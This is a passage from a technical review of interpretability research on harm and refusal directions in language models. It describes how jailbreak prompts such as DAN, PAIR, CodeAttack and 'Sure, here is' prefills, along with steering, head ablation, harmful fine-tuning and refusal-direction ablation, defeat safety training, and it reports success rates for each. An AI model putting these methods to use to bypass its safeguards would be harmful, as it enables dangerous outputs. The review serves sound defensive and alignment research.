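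A more careful approach is to compare each harmful request with a harmless counterpart. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that a harm direction computed this way in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, separated harmful from harmless requests by about five standard deviations. The direction's cosine with the refusal direction was 0.16.

Part of a model's representation of harm seems to form before safety training. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, an exploratory study of the open model OLMo, took harm directions from different stages of training and used them to steer the finished chat model. Directions from late pretraining had a modest effect, and directions from later stages had a much stronger one.

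In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) separated harm from refusal by switching off the attention heads most responsible for refusals. With these heads off, they trained a probe to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts and used its direction as the harm direction. To find the refusal direction, they measured how much the heads changed the activations on each prompt, then trained a second probe to distinguish the changes on harmful prompts from those on harmless ones. This cancels out any effect the heads have on both kinds of prompt.

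In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the two directions pointed almost opposite ways in early layers, with a cosine near −0.9, and were nearly unrelated in late ones. Steering affected the three models quite differently.

| Intervention and result | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the harm direction: ambiguous prompts that the model takes in a harmful sense | 42% | 74% | 96% |
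| Share of those prompts that it refuses | 9.5% | 93.2% | 93.8% |
| Add the refusal direction: everyday instructions refused | 96% | 42% | 18% |
| No intervention: harmful requests answered | 2% | 44% | 18% |
| Subtract the refusal direction: harmful requests answered | 80% | 82% | 76% |
| Subtract the harm direction: harmful requests answered | 24% | 98% | 94% |

The separation is clearest in Llama. Adding the harm direction gave its stories darker themes but rarely made it refuse. In Mistral and Qwen, the same change nearly always led to a refusal. Subtracting the harm direction also made these two models answer harmful requests at least as often as subtracting the refusal direction did. However, the share that Qwen answered after the harm direction was subtracted fell to 44% on a second benchmark with more procedural requests. Two directions can therefore be almost perpendicular even when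 one strongly influences the other.

Wu and colleagues also amplified the harm direction up to twentyfold while the refusal heads were off, and saw no refusals. But they had chosen those heads for their role in refusal, so the result mostly confirms that refusal depends on them.

### Four directions in the prompt and the answer

A model could miss the harm in a disguised request but recognise it while writing the answer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) looked for this by computing harm and refusal directions in both the request and the answer, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

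| Direction | Where they read the activations | What they subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, prompt | Last token of the instruction | Harmless requests from harmful requests |
| Refusal, prompt | Template token after the instruction | Harmless requests from harmful requests |
| Harm, answer | Average of the first 32 answer tokens | Harmless answers from harmful answers |
| Refusal, answer | Average of the first 32 answer tokens | Harmful answers from refusals |

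The prompt directions came from 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests. To obtain harmful answers, the team removed the prompt's refusal direction while the model responded. This gave each harmful request both a refusal and a harmful answer, and subtracting one from the other removed most of the request's subject matter.

The main evidence that the four directions are not redundant is their cosine similarities. In Llama, all four overlapped heavily at layer 12. By layer 27, the two harm directions were still aligned with each other, as were the two refusal directions, but the harm directions had become less similar to the refusal directions. In the answer, the cosine between harm and refusal fell from 0.45 to 0.27. Chua and colleagues call such pairs nearly perpendicular, though 0.27 is far above the few hundredths expected by chance.

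In Qwen, by contrast, the cosine between harm and refusal in the answer rose from 0.42 at layer 12 to 0.69 at layer 27, so the two were closer to a single direction. The prompt and answer versions of each concept had a cosine of only about 0.3. The team found broadly the same structure in Mistral, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, but harm and refusal separated more clearly in the prompt in some families than in others.

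The average for harmful answers is added when calculating the harm direction and subtracted when calculating the refusal direction. The positive cosines in the answer therefore mean that refusals lie further along the harm direction than harmful answers do. In both models, a monitor that used only this direction at layer 27 would on average give refusals a higher harm score than harmful answers.

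Cosines don't show whether the model uses the directions. The closest thing to a causal test was a training method that taught the models to activate the harm and refusal directions together, in both the prompt and the answer. It lowered the average success rate of four jailbreaks from 43.0% to 9.2% for Llama and from 63.2% to 13.3% for Qwen. Ordinary refusal training on the same data lowered it only to 15.7% for Llama and 25.7% for Qwen. Linking the directions therefore helped more than ordinary training, but the experiment changed several directions at once. Training only the prompt directions or only the answer directions protected the models about as well on average, but the two versions differed in which jailbreaks they stopped best. This supports the view that the prompt and answer positions carry different information.

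### Must every route act on the refusal direction?

The original finding suggests a simple argument for a common mechanism:

1. Every refusal depends on the refusal direction.
2. Every route to harmful compliance has to prevent a refusal.
3. The only way to prevent a refusal is to act on something it depends on.

The removal and addition tests don't establish that refusals depend only on the refusal direction. Without that assumption, the three premises don't imply that every route acts on it. Suppose a model refuses when two independent signals add up to more than 1, and a harmful request sets each to 0.8. Removing either signal leaves 0.8, so the model complies. Adding 1.1 to either signal makes it refuse a harmless request. Both signals would pass the tests that Arditi and colleagues used, yet one route could suppress the first signal and another route the second. The independent directions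 that Wollschläger and colleagues found make this a realistic possibility.

Even if a model has a single refusal direction, a route could act earlier by interfering with the model's recognition of harm. Subtracting the harm direction made Mistral answer 98% of harmful requests. Measurements along the refusal direction alone could not distinguish this intervention from deleting the refusal direction.

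A route could also act after the model has processed the prompt. Attention only carries information forward, so a prefill, which is text placed at the start of the model's answer, cannot change activations at the prompt's tokens, including those along the refusal direction. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) studied this in four models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, with further checks on models of up to 14 billion. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, beginning the answer with "Sure, here is" cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. The harmful requests that the model now answered had an average score of 0.975 on a harm probe at the last prompt token, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests.

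The argument could still hold if the prefill suppresses the refusal direction later, in the answer. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every token, so their experiment doesn't rule this out. Kwon found that adding the harm direction to the first half of the answer restored refusals for 42% of requests, compared with only 6% for the second half. Copying in activations from a run in which the model refused restored 74%, while a random control restored none. But in the Qwen models, no single direction controlled the decision whether to refuse. The closest candidates predicted it with an AUROC of at most 0.73, and none of them worked for steering.

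The prefill seems to work largely through the model's general tendency to continue a text as it began, without needing to switch off a refusal mechanism. Kwon blocked the early part of the answer from attending to the prefill in a base model, which had never had safety training. The share of harmful continuations fell from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%.

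Emergent misalignment falls outside the argument, since a model that gives malicious answers to harmless questions has no refusal to prevent.

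## Whether different jailbreak prompts work in the same way

Some jailbreak prompts ask the model to play a character with no rules, some hide the request in a programming exercise, and some append a string of characters that a search algorithm found. Because they all act on the same weights, researchers can compare their effects within one network. The results conflict, partly because the experiments test different claims about what the prompts share.

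### One attack's vector against other attacks

The main evidence for a common mechanism comes from steering. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, a study they first posted in 2024, computed a jailbreak vector for each type of attack. They compared a model's activations on the same harmful requests with and without the attack, and averaged the differences:

$$v_A = \text{mean over requests } q \text{ of } \big[x(q \text{ with attack } A) - x(q)\big]$$

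The same request appears in both terms, so its subject largely cancels out, leaving mainly the effect of the attack. The researchers then steered the model with $v_A$ while it processed requests that used a different attack, $B$. If undoing the effect of $A$ also stops $B$, the two attacks may share an effect.

*Jailbreak steering generalization* (Ball and Panickssery, 2024) reports that vectors from one cluster of attacks helped to prevent attacks from other clusters, and that this transfer was clearly better than chance for a wide range of attacks. They tested four chat models: Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. Ball and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, and induced harmful answers by adding a jailbreak vector.

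The transfer was weaker on MPT 7B and for two attacks, "distractors", which places the harmful request among unrelated questions, and "wikipedia_with_title", which asks for an encyclopedia article. Results for optimised suffixes were also poor at first, because the team had reused existing suffixes that succeeded only about 3% of the time on Vicuna 13B, which left a vector almost nothing to prevent. When the team optimised a suffix for each prompt, the results resembled those for other effective attacks.

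At layer 20, the vectors group by kind of attack, with separate clusters for personas, fictional settings and changes of writing style. Each vector therefore seems to combine a shared part with a part specific to its kind of attack.

To find out what the jailbreaks might share, Ball and colleagues computed a harm direction from harmful and harmless prompts and measured its strength across the tokens of each request. In most of the models, jailbreaks lowered this harm signal at the end of the instruction. However, the size of the drop did not match how well an attack worked. "Distractors" lowered the signal a lot but did not have the highest success rate. The researchers accept that suppressing this signal may not be the only mechanism, and call their evidence preliminary.

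### Probes that fail on unfamiliar attacks

Probe results suggest that different jailbreaks have less in common. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts by applying 35 attacks to 300 harmful requests. They ran the attempts on five models of about 3 to 8 billion parameters and trained probes on the last token of the prompt to predict which attempts would succeed. On new attempts that used attacks seen in training, the probes were right over 80% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Ministral-8B, and at least 70% of the time in Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

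The team then took the ten most successful attacks and left each one out of the training data in turn. Average accuracy in these tests ranged from 41% to 64% in four of the models, depending on the model and type of probe. It was higher, at 74% to 79%, in Ministral, which according to the team had no explicit safety fine-tuning. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit distinct features of the prompt.

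Low accuracy is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it looks, because accuracy depends on the threshold a probe uses to separate success from failure. In Llama-3.2-3B, even the best attack succeeded only 14% of the time, so a probe that always predicted failure would have been right at least 86% of the time on any unfamiliar attack. The probes averaged 55% to 64%, so they must have predicted many successes that never happened. An unfamiliar attack may have raised the scores of all attempts, while successful attempts still scored higher than failed ones. AUROC would be a better measure here because it depends only on how the probe ranks the attempts.

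One result from the same study fits a shared mechanism better. The team used probes trained on the full mixture of attacks to steer the models on 100 plain harmful requests. The table shows the average share of requests that the five models answered.

| Intervention | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 21.0% |
| Steer towards jailbreak success, linear probe | 27.8% |
| Steer towards jailbreak success, small neural network as probe | 41.0% |
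| Steer away from jailbreak success, linear probe | 15.2% |
| Steer away from jailbreak success, small neural network as probe | 4.8% |

Probes trained on jailbreaks thus also affected requests that contained no jailbreak. But a single nonlinear probe can respond to different features in different inputs, so it does not imply a single mechanism. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes could not capture.

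The two studies also measure different things. A jailbreak vector represents the average effect of adding an attack to a request. A success probe has to distinguish attempts that work from attempts that fail, often when both use the same attack. All attacks could therefore push a model in the same direction even if the reasons some requests get through differ between attacks.

### Three attacks with different profiles

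Chua and colleagues measured harm and refusal separately so they could see which of the two an attack lowers. They chose three attacks with very different methods. DAN ("Do Anything Now") gives the model a persona that ignores its rules. PAIR uses another language model to reword the request repeatedly until it works. CodeAttack disguises the request as a code-completion task. The profiles below are from layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen2.5-7B showed similar patterns.

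| Successful attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Active | Suppressed | Both strong |
| PAIR | Suppressed | Active | Both strong |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed | Both weak, but distinct from harmless answers |

DAN shows that not every jailbreak works by hiding a request's harmfulness from the model. PAIR is harder to explain, because the refusal signal was active and the model still answered. This conflicts with the paper's summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model reads the prompt. A high reading on this direction at one point in the network therefore does not guarantee a refusal. The decision may depend on other layers or tokens, or on something other than this direction.

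The harm signal returns during the answer, which suggests that DAN and PAIR bypass a check on the prompt but don't stop the model from detecting harm in what it writes. The strength of this effect is uncertain, however, because the team measured each attack's signal at the token where it peaked, which favours high values.

Checking which attacks a single fix stops is a better test of whether the profiles matter. The team's training method, which links the harm and refusal directions, had very uneven effects on the four attacks in their benchmark. PAP rewrites requests with persuasive arguments, and DeepInception places them in nested fictional scenes.

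| Attack | Success on Llama, before and after | Success on Qwen, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| PAP | 65.5% → 1.0% | 72.8% → 4.0% |
| PAIR | 47.0% → 6.0% | 74.8% → 14.0% |
| DeepInception | 24.5% → 1.0% | 63.7% → 1.0% |
| CodeAttack | 35.0% → 29.0% | 41.7% → 34.0% |

After this training, the activations for DAN and PAIR prompts moved towards those for plain harmful requests, while the activations for CodeAttack prompts stayed among those for harmless ones. Chua and colleagues explain that their method amplifies an existing signal, and that CodeAttack prompts produce almost none. Ordinary refusal training on the same data raised CodeAttack's success rate to 45.5% on Llama and 50.5% on Qwen.

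Three of the attacks have enough in common for one repair to stop most of them, and CodeAttack lacks the features that repair depends on. However, on Llama-3.1-70B the same method cut CodeAttack's success rate from 68.8% to 24.2%, and on the 8B model, combining the method with preference training lowered it to 6%.

### What a prefill leaves untouched

A prefill is an even clearer exception to harm suppression. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the opening "Sure, here is" stopped nearly all refusals, but Kwon's probe on the last prompt token separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly (AUROC 0.996). Refusals fell by a similar amount in three other small models and somewhat less in two larger ones.

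| Model | Refusals without prefill | Refusals with prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% |
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8B | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98% | 24% |
| Phi-3-medium, 14B | 100% | 15% |

Kwon points out that a prefill comes after the prompt, so it cannot change the prompt's activations. The probe would have scored 0.996 with any prefill, so the score does not show that the harm signal survived the attack. Kwon also notes that, for the same reason, a monitor that reads the prompt and flags every prefill attack has only been shown to recognise plain harmful requests.

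The experiment shows that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it, so a jailbreak does not have to lower the prompt's harm signal. It does not show how well that signal would hold up if an attack reworded the prompt. The probe scored 0.97 on average for harmful requests worded like its training data, but only 0.49 for unsafe requests from another source, which suggests that wording alone can lower the probe's score.

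The harm signal may still affect whether the model refuses. The experiment with the full prefill couldn't test this, because the model answered nearly every request. Kwon therefore weakened the prefill until the model refused 41 requests and answered 29. The harm probe then predicted which requests the model would refuse with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.72, while prompt length and the number of alarming words had no predictive value. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the harm signal makes refusal more likely and that a strong prefill overrides it.

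The prefill has its effect early in the answer. When Kwon blocked the first few generated tokens from attending to it, refusals rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of answers containing harmful instructions fell from 51% to 18%. Blocking the same amount of attention to other tokens gave 1% and 50%, and blocking attention to the prefill later in the answer changed little. The intervention could not affect the first generated token, so it tests what keeps the model answering rather than what makes it start.

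The same intervention also reduced harmful continuations in base models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which again points to language models' ordinary tendency to continue a text as it began. Safety training mainly changes what happens when that tendency weakens. The chat model shifted about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal words as the base model did.

An agreeable prefill produces harmful instructions only if it also commits the model to the harmful task. After "Sure, here is a poem about", the model gave no harmful instructions, though it hardly ever refused. Longer commitments are harder to undo. Adding the harm direction early in the answer restored 86% of refusals after the single word "Sure", but at most 12% after an opening that committed the model to a detailed step-by-step guide.

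### Attention heads and the route to "Sure"

Measurements at a single layer can miss signals that persist elsewhere in the network. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, looked for such signals in individual attention heads of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They took the refusal direction from a middle layer and traced it backwards through the matrices of earlier heads, which gave each head $h$ its own direction $r_h$. The head's contribution to the refusal signal is then

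$$s_h(x) = o_h(x) \cdot r_h,$$

where $o_h(x)$ is its output at the end of the instruction.

They compared these scores for harmless requests, refused harmful requests, and successful jailbreak versions of the same harmful requests. Some heads, mostly in early layers, responded to the plain harmful requests but not to the jailbreak versions. Others, in the middle layers, responded to the plain harmful requests and even more strongly to the jailbreak versions. The words of the jailbreak template, rather than those of the request inside it, suppressed the early heads' response.

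Yin and colleagues sorted the heads by whether their scores fell or rose, so the two groups are partly a product of the method. The ablations are more informative. When just eight of the early heads were suppressed, compliance with harmful requests that the models normally refused rose from 0% to over 95%. Removing the middle-layer heads substantially weakened the signal that persists under attack. The researchers conclude that suppressing the early heads is sufficient for a jailbreak, but that real attacks may also use other pathways.

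It is unclear whether all attacks quieten the same heads. The team classified the heads on a mixture of attacks, including optimised suffixes, PAIR and long lists of example dialogues, and averaging over this mixture could hide differences between attacks. Only 378 of about 10,000 attempts on Llama-2, and 176 on Llama-3, met the requirement that the model refuse the original request and answer the jailbreak version. It is also unclear whether the surviving signal represents harm or refusal, because the team used the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts, which mixes the two.

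He, Wang and colleagues, in *JailbreakScope*, make a broader claim. They studied seven attacks on five models and found one general pattern, in which jailbreaks strengthen the components that promote agreement and weaken those that promote refusal. In their account, this shifts the model's activations towards those for safe requests. Their method connects the components to the activations in four steps:

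1. Train a probe at each layer to separate harmful from harmless prompts, and take the direction along which it separates them.
2. Convert that direction into words with the model's final matrix, to find a token that stands for agreement, such as "Sure", and one that stands for refusal, such as "Sorry".
3. Score every attention head and MLP block by how much its output favours the refusal token over the agreement token, and keep the components that stand out.
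4. Follow both the probe's verdict and the activity of those components through the answer, token by token, and measure how closely they move together.

For a component $c$ with output $F_c(x)$, the score in the third step is

$$s_c(x) = F_c(x) \cdot u_{\text{Sorry}} - F_c(x) \cdot u_{\text{Sure}},$$

where each $u$ is the column of the final matrix for that word.

The two measurements were strongly correlated across attacks and models. But both use the same probe direction, so some correlation is expected. The general pattern is also partly unavoidable, because any attack that makes a model output "Sure" instead of "Sorry" must change the balance between the components that produce those words. He and colleagues therefore give good evidence that the attacks converge near the output, but their method is less suited to showing whether the attacks take the same path there. The score measures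 only a component's direct contribution and ignores its influence on later layers.

Their finding that jailbreaks make harmful requests look safe is in tension with Yin and colleagues' finding that signals persist in the middle layers. Both can be true if some heads keep responding to harm while the total in the residual stream looks harmless. An older study by Zou and colleagues favours persistence, since the model still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks (cited in Kumar and Ahuja, 2026, *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*).

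Kumar and Ahuja doubt that any single explanation covers all attacks, or even all uses of one attack, so they explain each jailbreak separately. Their method starts from a successful jailbreak and the plain request that the model refused. For each sparse autoencoder feature at each token, it estimates how far copying in the value from the plain request would move the model's first word back towards the original refusal. It makes the change with the largest estimated effect, recalculates the estimates and repeats. In Llama-3.1-8B, about six changes were enough on average, while two earlier methods usually failed even after 20.

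In one case, a "Developer Mode" prompt got Llama-3.1-8B to explain how to acquire illegal firearms. The model refused again after researchers strengthened a layer 11 feature that responds to harmful requests and weakened another in the same layer that responds to harmless requests for code. This single attack thus seems to have both hidden the harm and made the request resemble a programming task.

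Restoring the refusal at layer 3 took five changes. The last strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions, and Kumar and Ahuja could not explain why. The method also identifies refusals by the first word alone, and the smallest change that restores a refusal may not be the change the attack relied on.

### Why one vector can stop many attacks

When subtracting one jailbreak vector stops many attacks, the attacks may share a mechanism, or subtracting the vector may just make the model more cautious.

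A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model refuses when a signal $r$ exceeds 1, and a plain harmful request sets $r$ to 2. Attack A lowers $r$ by 1.5, to 0.5. Attack B leaves $r$ at 2 but raises the threshold to 3. Subtracting A's vector under attack B adds 1.5 to $r$, bringing it to 3.5, so the model refuses even though the two attacks work in completely different ways. B's vector does not change $r$ and cannot stop A.

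Transfer in both directions is therefore better evidence of a shared effect than transfer in one. The wide range of attacks in Ball and colleagues' results also supports their hypothesis. If vectors from many attacks can restore refusals, those attacks probably push activations away from refusal in a similar way. But they might do so for different reasons, such as a persona that permits anything or wording that hides the harm.

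As a control, Ball and colleagues computed a vector from requests translated into Italian, a change that hardly works as a jailbreak. The vector still stopped many attacks, and nearly all in Qwen1.5 14B. A vector can therefore stop jailbreaks without containing whatever makes them succeed.

The Italian result is consistent with translation and attack A acting on the same signal to different degrees. In the example, translation might lower $r$ by 0.8, to 1.2, which is too little to prevent a refusal. Subtracting the translation vector under attack A would still raise $r$ from 0.5 to 1.3 and bring the refusal back. But the result does mean that we cannot identify the cause of a jailbreak from whether subtracting a vector stops it.

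Greater caution should also make the model refuse some harmless requests. If a harmless request has an $r$ of 0, subtracting A's vector raises $r$ to 1.5, and the model refuses. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering vectors more generally make models refuse more harmless prompts, and that they alter the success rates of jailbreaks by interfering with refusal. Removing the part of a vector that lies along the refusal direction reduced this interference but did not eliminate it, so caution, if it means only a shift along one refusal direction, is not the whole explanation either.

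A vector could also work by disrupting the attack without making the model more cautious. In Kwon's prefill experiments, replacing the activation at the start of the answer with the average for harmful prompts restored every refusal, but so did using the average for harmless prompts, which is unlikely to signal harm. Random directions restored 14% of refusals on average and 60% at most. Ball and Panickssery report better-than-chance transfer, so disruption alone is unlikely to explain their results as a whole, but it could account for part of the effect.

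The most plausible explanation is that many jailbreak prompts weaken a common set of signals that support refusal, but do so in different ways. That would explain why jailbreak vectors transfer widely while the profiles of DAN, PAIR and CodeAttack differ. Researchers could test this more precisely by removing the refusal and harm directions from each jailbreak vector and checking whether the remainder still stops other attacks without causing refusals of harmless requests. If it did, the attacks would share something more specific than their effect on the model's caution.

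## How fine-tuning and weight editing remove refusals

Unlike jailbreak prompts, fine-tuning and refusal ablation can change a model's weights. These changes might delete the refusal signal, change its direction, or leave it in place but stop it from affecting the answer. The model would behave much the same in each case. Kabir and Tiganj looked for internal differences by making harmful versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in three ways.

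### Three routes to a near-maximal score

Supervised fine-tuning trained each model to imitate harmful answers to 64 harmful requests. Reinforcement learning used 64 requests without answers. The model wrote four answers to each, another language model scored them by how badly they violated a safety policy, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. Refusal ablation removed the refusal direction from selected weight matrices.

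All six resulting models scored close to 5 on a 1-to-5 harmfulness scale for two sets of harmful requests, but they differed widely on other tests. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Test | Model | Original | Reinforcement learning | Ablation | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions | Qwen | 68.9 | 66.8 | 69.5 | 24.9 |
| | Llama | 60.3 | 60.9 | 60.9 | 23.6 |
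| School maths problems | Qwen | 83.8 | 83.7 | 84.7 | 74.6 |
| | Llama | 76.9 | 77.5 | 77.0 | 2.4 |
| Programming tasks | Qwen | 85.4 | 84.1 | 84.8 | 71.3 |
| | Llama | 68.3 | 68.9 | 66.5 | 0.0 |
| Compliance on further harmful requests | Qwen | 23.6 | 74.4 | 68.7 | 67.3 |
| | Llama | 23.3 | 80.7 | 77.6 | 46.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning did by far the most damage. The Llama version trained this way could no longer write a working program, and it complied with only 46% of the further harmful requests, compared with about 80% for the other two Llama versions. The three versions are therefore equally harmful only on the two original sets of requests, and any internal differences between them may partly result from the damage to the supervised fine-tuned version.

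Kabir and Tiganj acknowledge that the greater damage from supervised fine-tuning may come partly from differences in training settings. The learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, was 100 times higher for supervised fine-tuning than for reinforcement learning. They also found that stopping supervised training earlier left the models noticeably less harmful, so they couldn't easily match the routes on both harmfulness and damage.

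Reinforcement learning preserved most abilities but taught the models to comply with almost any request. When asked about things that do not exist, the original Llama model made up information 16.0% of the time. That rate rose to 97.0% after reinforcement learning and 98.3% after supervised fine-tuning, but fell to 12.5% after ablation. The researchers then gave the reinforcement-learning models 50 more training steps that rewarded them for admitting what they couldn't do. Llama's rate of made-up answers fell to 2.0%, and Qwen's fell from 98.8% to 78.8%. Compliance with harmful requests hardly changed in Qwen and fell by about five percentage points in Llama, so a model can relearn to decline impossible requests while still answering harmful ones.

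### Do the models still recognise harm?

Kabir and Tiganj had the models rate harmful requests instead of answering them. The models rated how far each request violated safety policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how likely a helpful answer would be to give usable harmful guidance. The ratings stayed close to those of the original models after reinforcement learning. Ablation weakened them somewhat in Qwen and barely changed them in Llama, while in both models they collapsed after supervised fine-tuning.

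This is good evidence that the reinforcement-learning models recognise harm and comply anyway. The collapse after supervised fine-tuning is harder to interpret because the models gave their ratings by answering multiple-choice questions, and Llama's accuracy on a multiple-choice science test had fallen from 51.8% to 32.5%, where guessing would give about 25%. A model that can no longer use an answer scale will seem unable to recognise harm even if it still represents harm internally.

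*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) describes removing the refusal direction from the recorded activations of four chat models and training new probes on what remained. The probes still separated harmful from harmless requests, with an AUROC of 0.949 in Qwen2.5 and over 0.99 in the other three models, so information about harm is not confined to the refusal direction. However, this test edits stored activations, so it doesn't show what a model computes when it runs with the direction ablated.

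Kabir and Tiganj also tested whether the models would act on what they recognised. They added an instruction to consider, before answering, whether a request was unsafe and whether a safe assistant should refuse it. The table shows the average harmfulness of the answers.

| Route | Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Qwen | 5.00 | 1.00 | −4.00 |
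| Reinforcement learning | Llama | 5.00 | 2.70 | −2.30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Qwen | 4.8 | 4.1 | −0.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Llama | 4.9 | 2.5 | −2.4 |

The researchers conclude that the instruction suppresses harmful answers after reinforcement learning and has a negligible effect after supervised fine-tuning. The Qwen results support this, but the Llama results do not. In Llama, the instruction lowered the score slightly more after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning, and the final score was also lower. Some of that drop could reflect muddled answers rather than refusals, because the supervised fine-tuned model had lost most of its other abilities. Even so, the Llama results don't show that reinforcement learning leaves a model more responsive to the instruction.

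### Restoring the refusal direction

The repair experiment is the closest Kabir and Tiganj come to a causal comparison. They ran the original and the harmful model on the same request and measured how far each activation $h$ extended along the original refusal direction, $\alpha = \hat{r}^{\top}h$. They then moved the harmful model's activation towards the original value:

$$h' = h + \lambda\,(\alpha_{\text{original}} - \alpha_{\text{harmful}})\,\hat{r}$$

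Setting $\lambda = 1$ restores the activation's original component along the refusal direction, and a larger $\lambda$ overshoots it. The researchers tried different layers and values of $\lambda$, reported the best repair for each model, and used random directions as a control.

In both Qwen and Llama, the repair restored refusals strongly after ablation, partly after reinforcement learning and essentially not at all after supervised fine-tuning. Success after ablation is close to guaranteed because the repair puts back what the edit removed, but it is still a useful check that the method can work.

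After reinforcement learning, the models kept much more of the original refusal signal than after supervised fine-tuning. The difference between the two values of $\alpha$ is therefore small, so the repair makes only a small correction unless $\lambda$ is large. The repair was partial, as one would expect if training had mainly made later layers less responsive to the signal, much like raising the threshold for refusal.

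Supervised fine-tuning weakened the signal and prevented the repair from working. Later layers may have stopped responding to the original direction, refusal may have come to depend on a different one, or the model may have been too damaged for one direction to help. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that the refusal direction's role differs between supervised fine-tuning and ablation, even when both produce near-maximal harmfulness scores.

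The similarity measurements rank the two kinds of training the same way. The reinforcement-learning models stayed closest to the originals by CKA and diverged mainly in later layers, while the supervised models moved furthest. A hundredfold difference in learning rate could produce that ranking on its own. How close the ablated models stayed to the originals depended on the model family.

The evidence of convergence is better within reinforcement learning. The researchers trained several models, each on eight requests from a single category such as privacy or violence. All except the one trained on privacy became harmful across 16 categories, with an average score of about 4.6. The trained models' activations also resembled each other's more than the original model's.

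Kabir and Tiganj did not repeat the training with different random seeds, so some of the differences could be due to chance variation between runs. They regard both the repair test and CKA as descriptive, and note that the repair test needs the original model's activations. These limits make the results weak evidence about what each kind of training does in general.

### Two fine-tuning attacks on one model

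Two forms of supervised fine-tuning can also differ from each other. *No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared two attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat, each using ten training examples. Explicit harmful fine-tuning pairs harmful instructions with harmful answers. Identity-shifting fine-tuning gives the model a new identity and teaches it to begin its answers with a self-introduction. Both raised average harmfulness from nearly 1 to about 4.5 out of 5, and the team compared versions with similar scores. They divided refusal into three stages.

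| Stage | After explicit harmful fine-tuning | After identity-shifting fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a harmful instruction | Harm signal fades in the upper layers | Harm signal much as in the original |
| Producing the first refusing words | Scores of refusing words fall by 7.0 on average | Scores of refusing words fall by 3.9 on average |
| Completing a refusal | Often turns harmful after a refusing opening | Turns harmful more often still |

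The scores in the second row are logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities for the next token.

To study recognition, Leong and colleagues built probes from the original model's activations and applied them to the fine-tuned models. The probes worked well from about layer 14 onwards. After explicit harmful fine-tuning, their performance dropped sharply beyond layer 19, but after identity shifting it stayed close to their performance on the original model. They conclude that explicit harmful fine-tuning disrupts the transmission of the harm signal. The signal may instead have changed direction, so that the original probes could not detect it. Training new probes on the fine-tuned model would help to distinguish these explanations.

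The two attacks were more alike near the output than earlier in the network. Both promoted agreeable openings, mainly through the last MLP and attention in the upper layers. Explicit harmful fine-tuning also made the MLPs in roughly layers 18 to 23 suppress refusal words, in the part of the network where the harm signal faded.

In the last stage, the team supplied the opening of a refusal and let the models continue. Even with openings of up to 50 tokens, the models still gave unsafe answers about half as often as without them. This counts against the idea that fine-tuning changes only the first few words of a model's answer. If it did, a refusing opening should have prevented most harmful answers, as it did for the Llama-2 base model in Qi and colleagues' experiments.

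In more recent work, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri tracked a set of refusal directions while fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on ten harmful examples. As training progressed, harmful requests activated the original directions less and less. Directions estimated again from the fine-tuned model also moved steadily away from the original ones.

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that the harm direction rotated by an average of 54.4° (cosine similarity 0.58). This is a large change, but the new direction was still clearly related to the original. Across five models, the probability of opening with a refusal fell from 52–92% to 3–7%. A defence that trained the models to keep their refusals reduced the rotation to 20.4°, without directly controlling the angle, and recovered 63–83% of the lost probability. The direction and the refusals changed together, but this doesn't establish which change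 caused the other.

### How harmless data can weaken refusals

In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang and colleagues propose that some harmless training examples teach a model to stop refusing, even though they contain no harmful answers to imitate. Chat models refuse certain harmless requests because the wording resembles that of a harmful one. Training a model to answer these requests can also lead it to answer harmful ones.

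The carry-over occurs only when the model initially refuses many of the training requests and has no narrow shortcut for telling them apart from other requests. In two experiments, Llama-3.1-8B initially refused 94% and 91% of the training requests. After training, it answered 5% of harmful requests in the experiment that allowed a shortcut and 69% in the one that did not. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap is large.

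This explanation probably doesn't cover all cases, because ordinary datasets contain few requests that a chat model would refuse. Guo, Chen and colleagues (*When Safety Routing Breaks*, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 everyday examples from Alpaca. The share of harmful requests that it answered harmfully rose from 6.2% to 75.4%.

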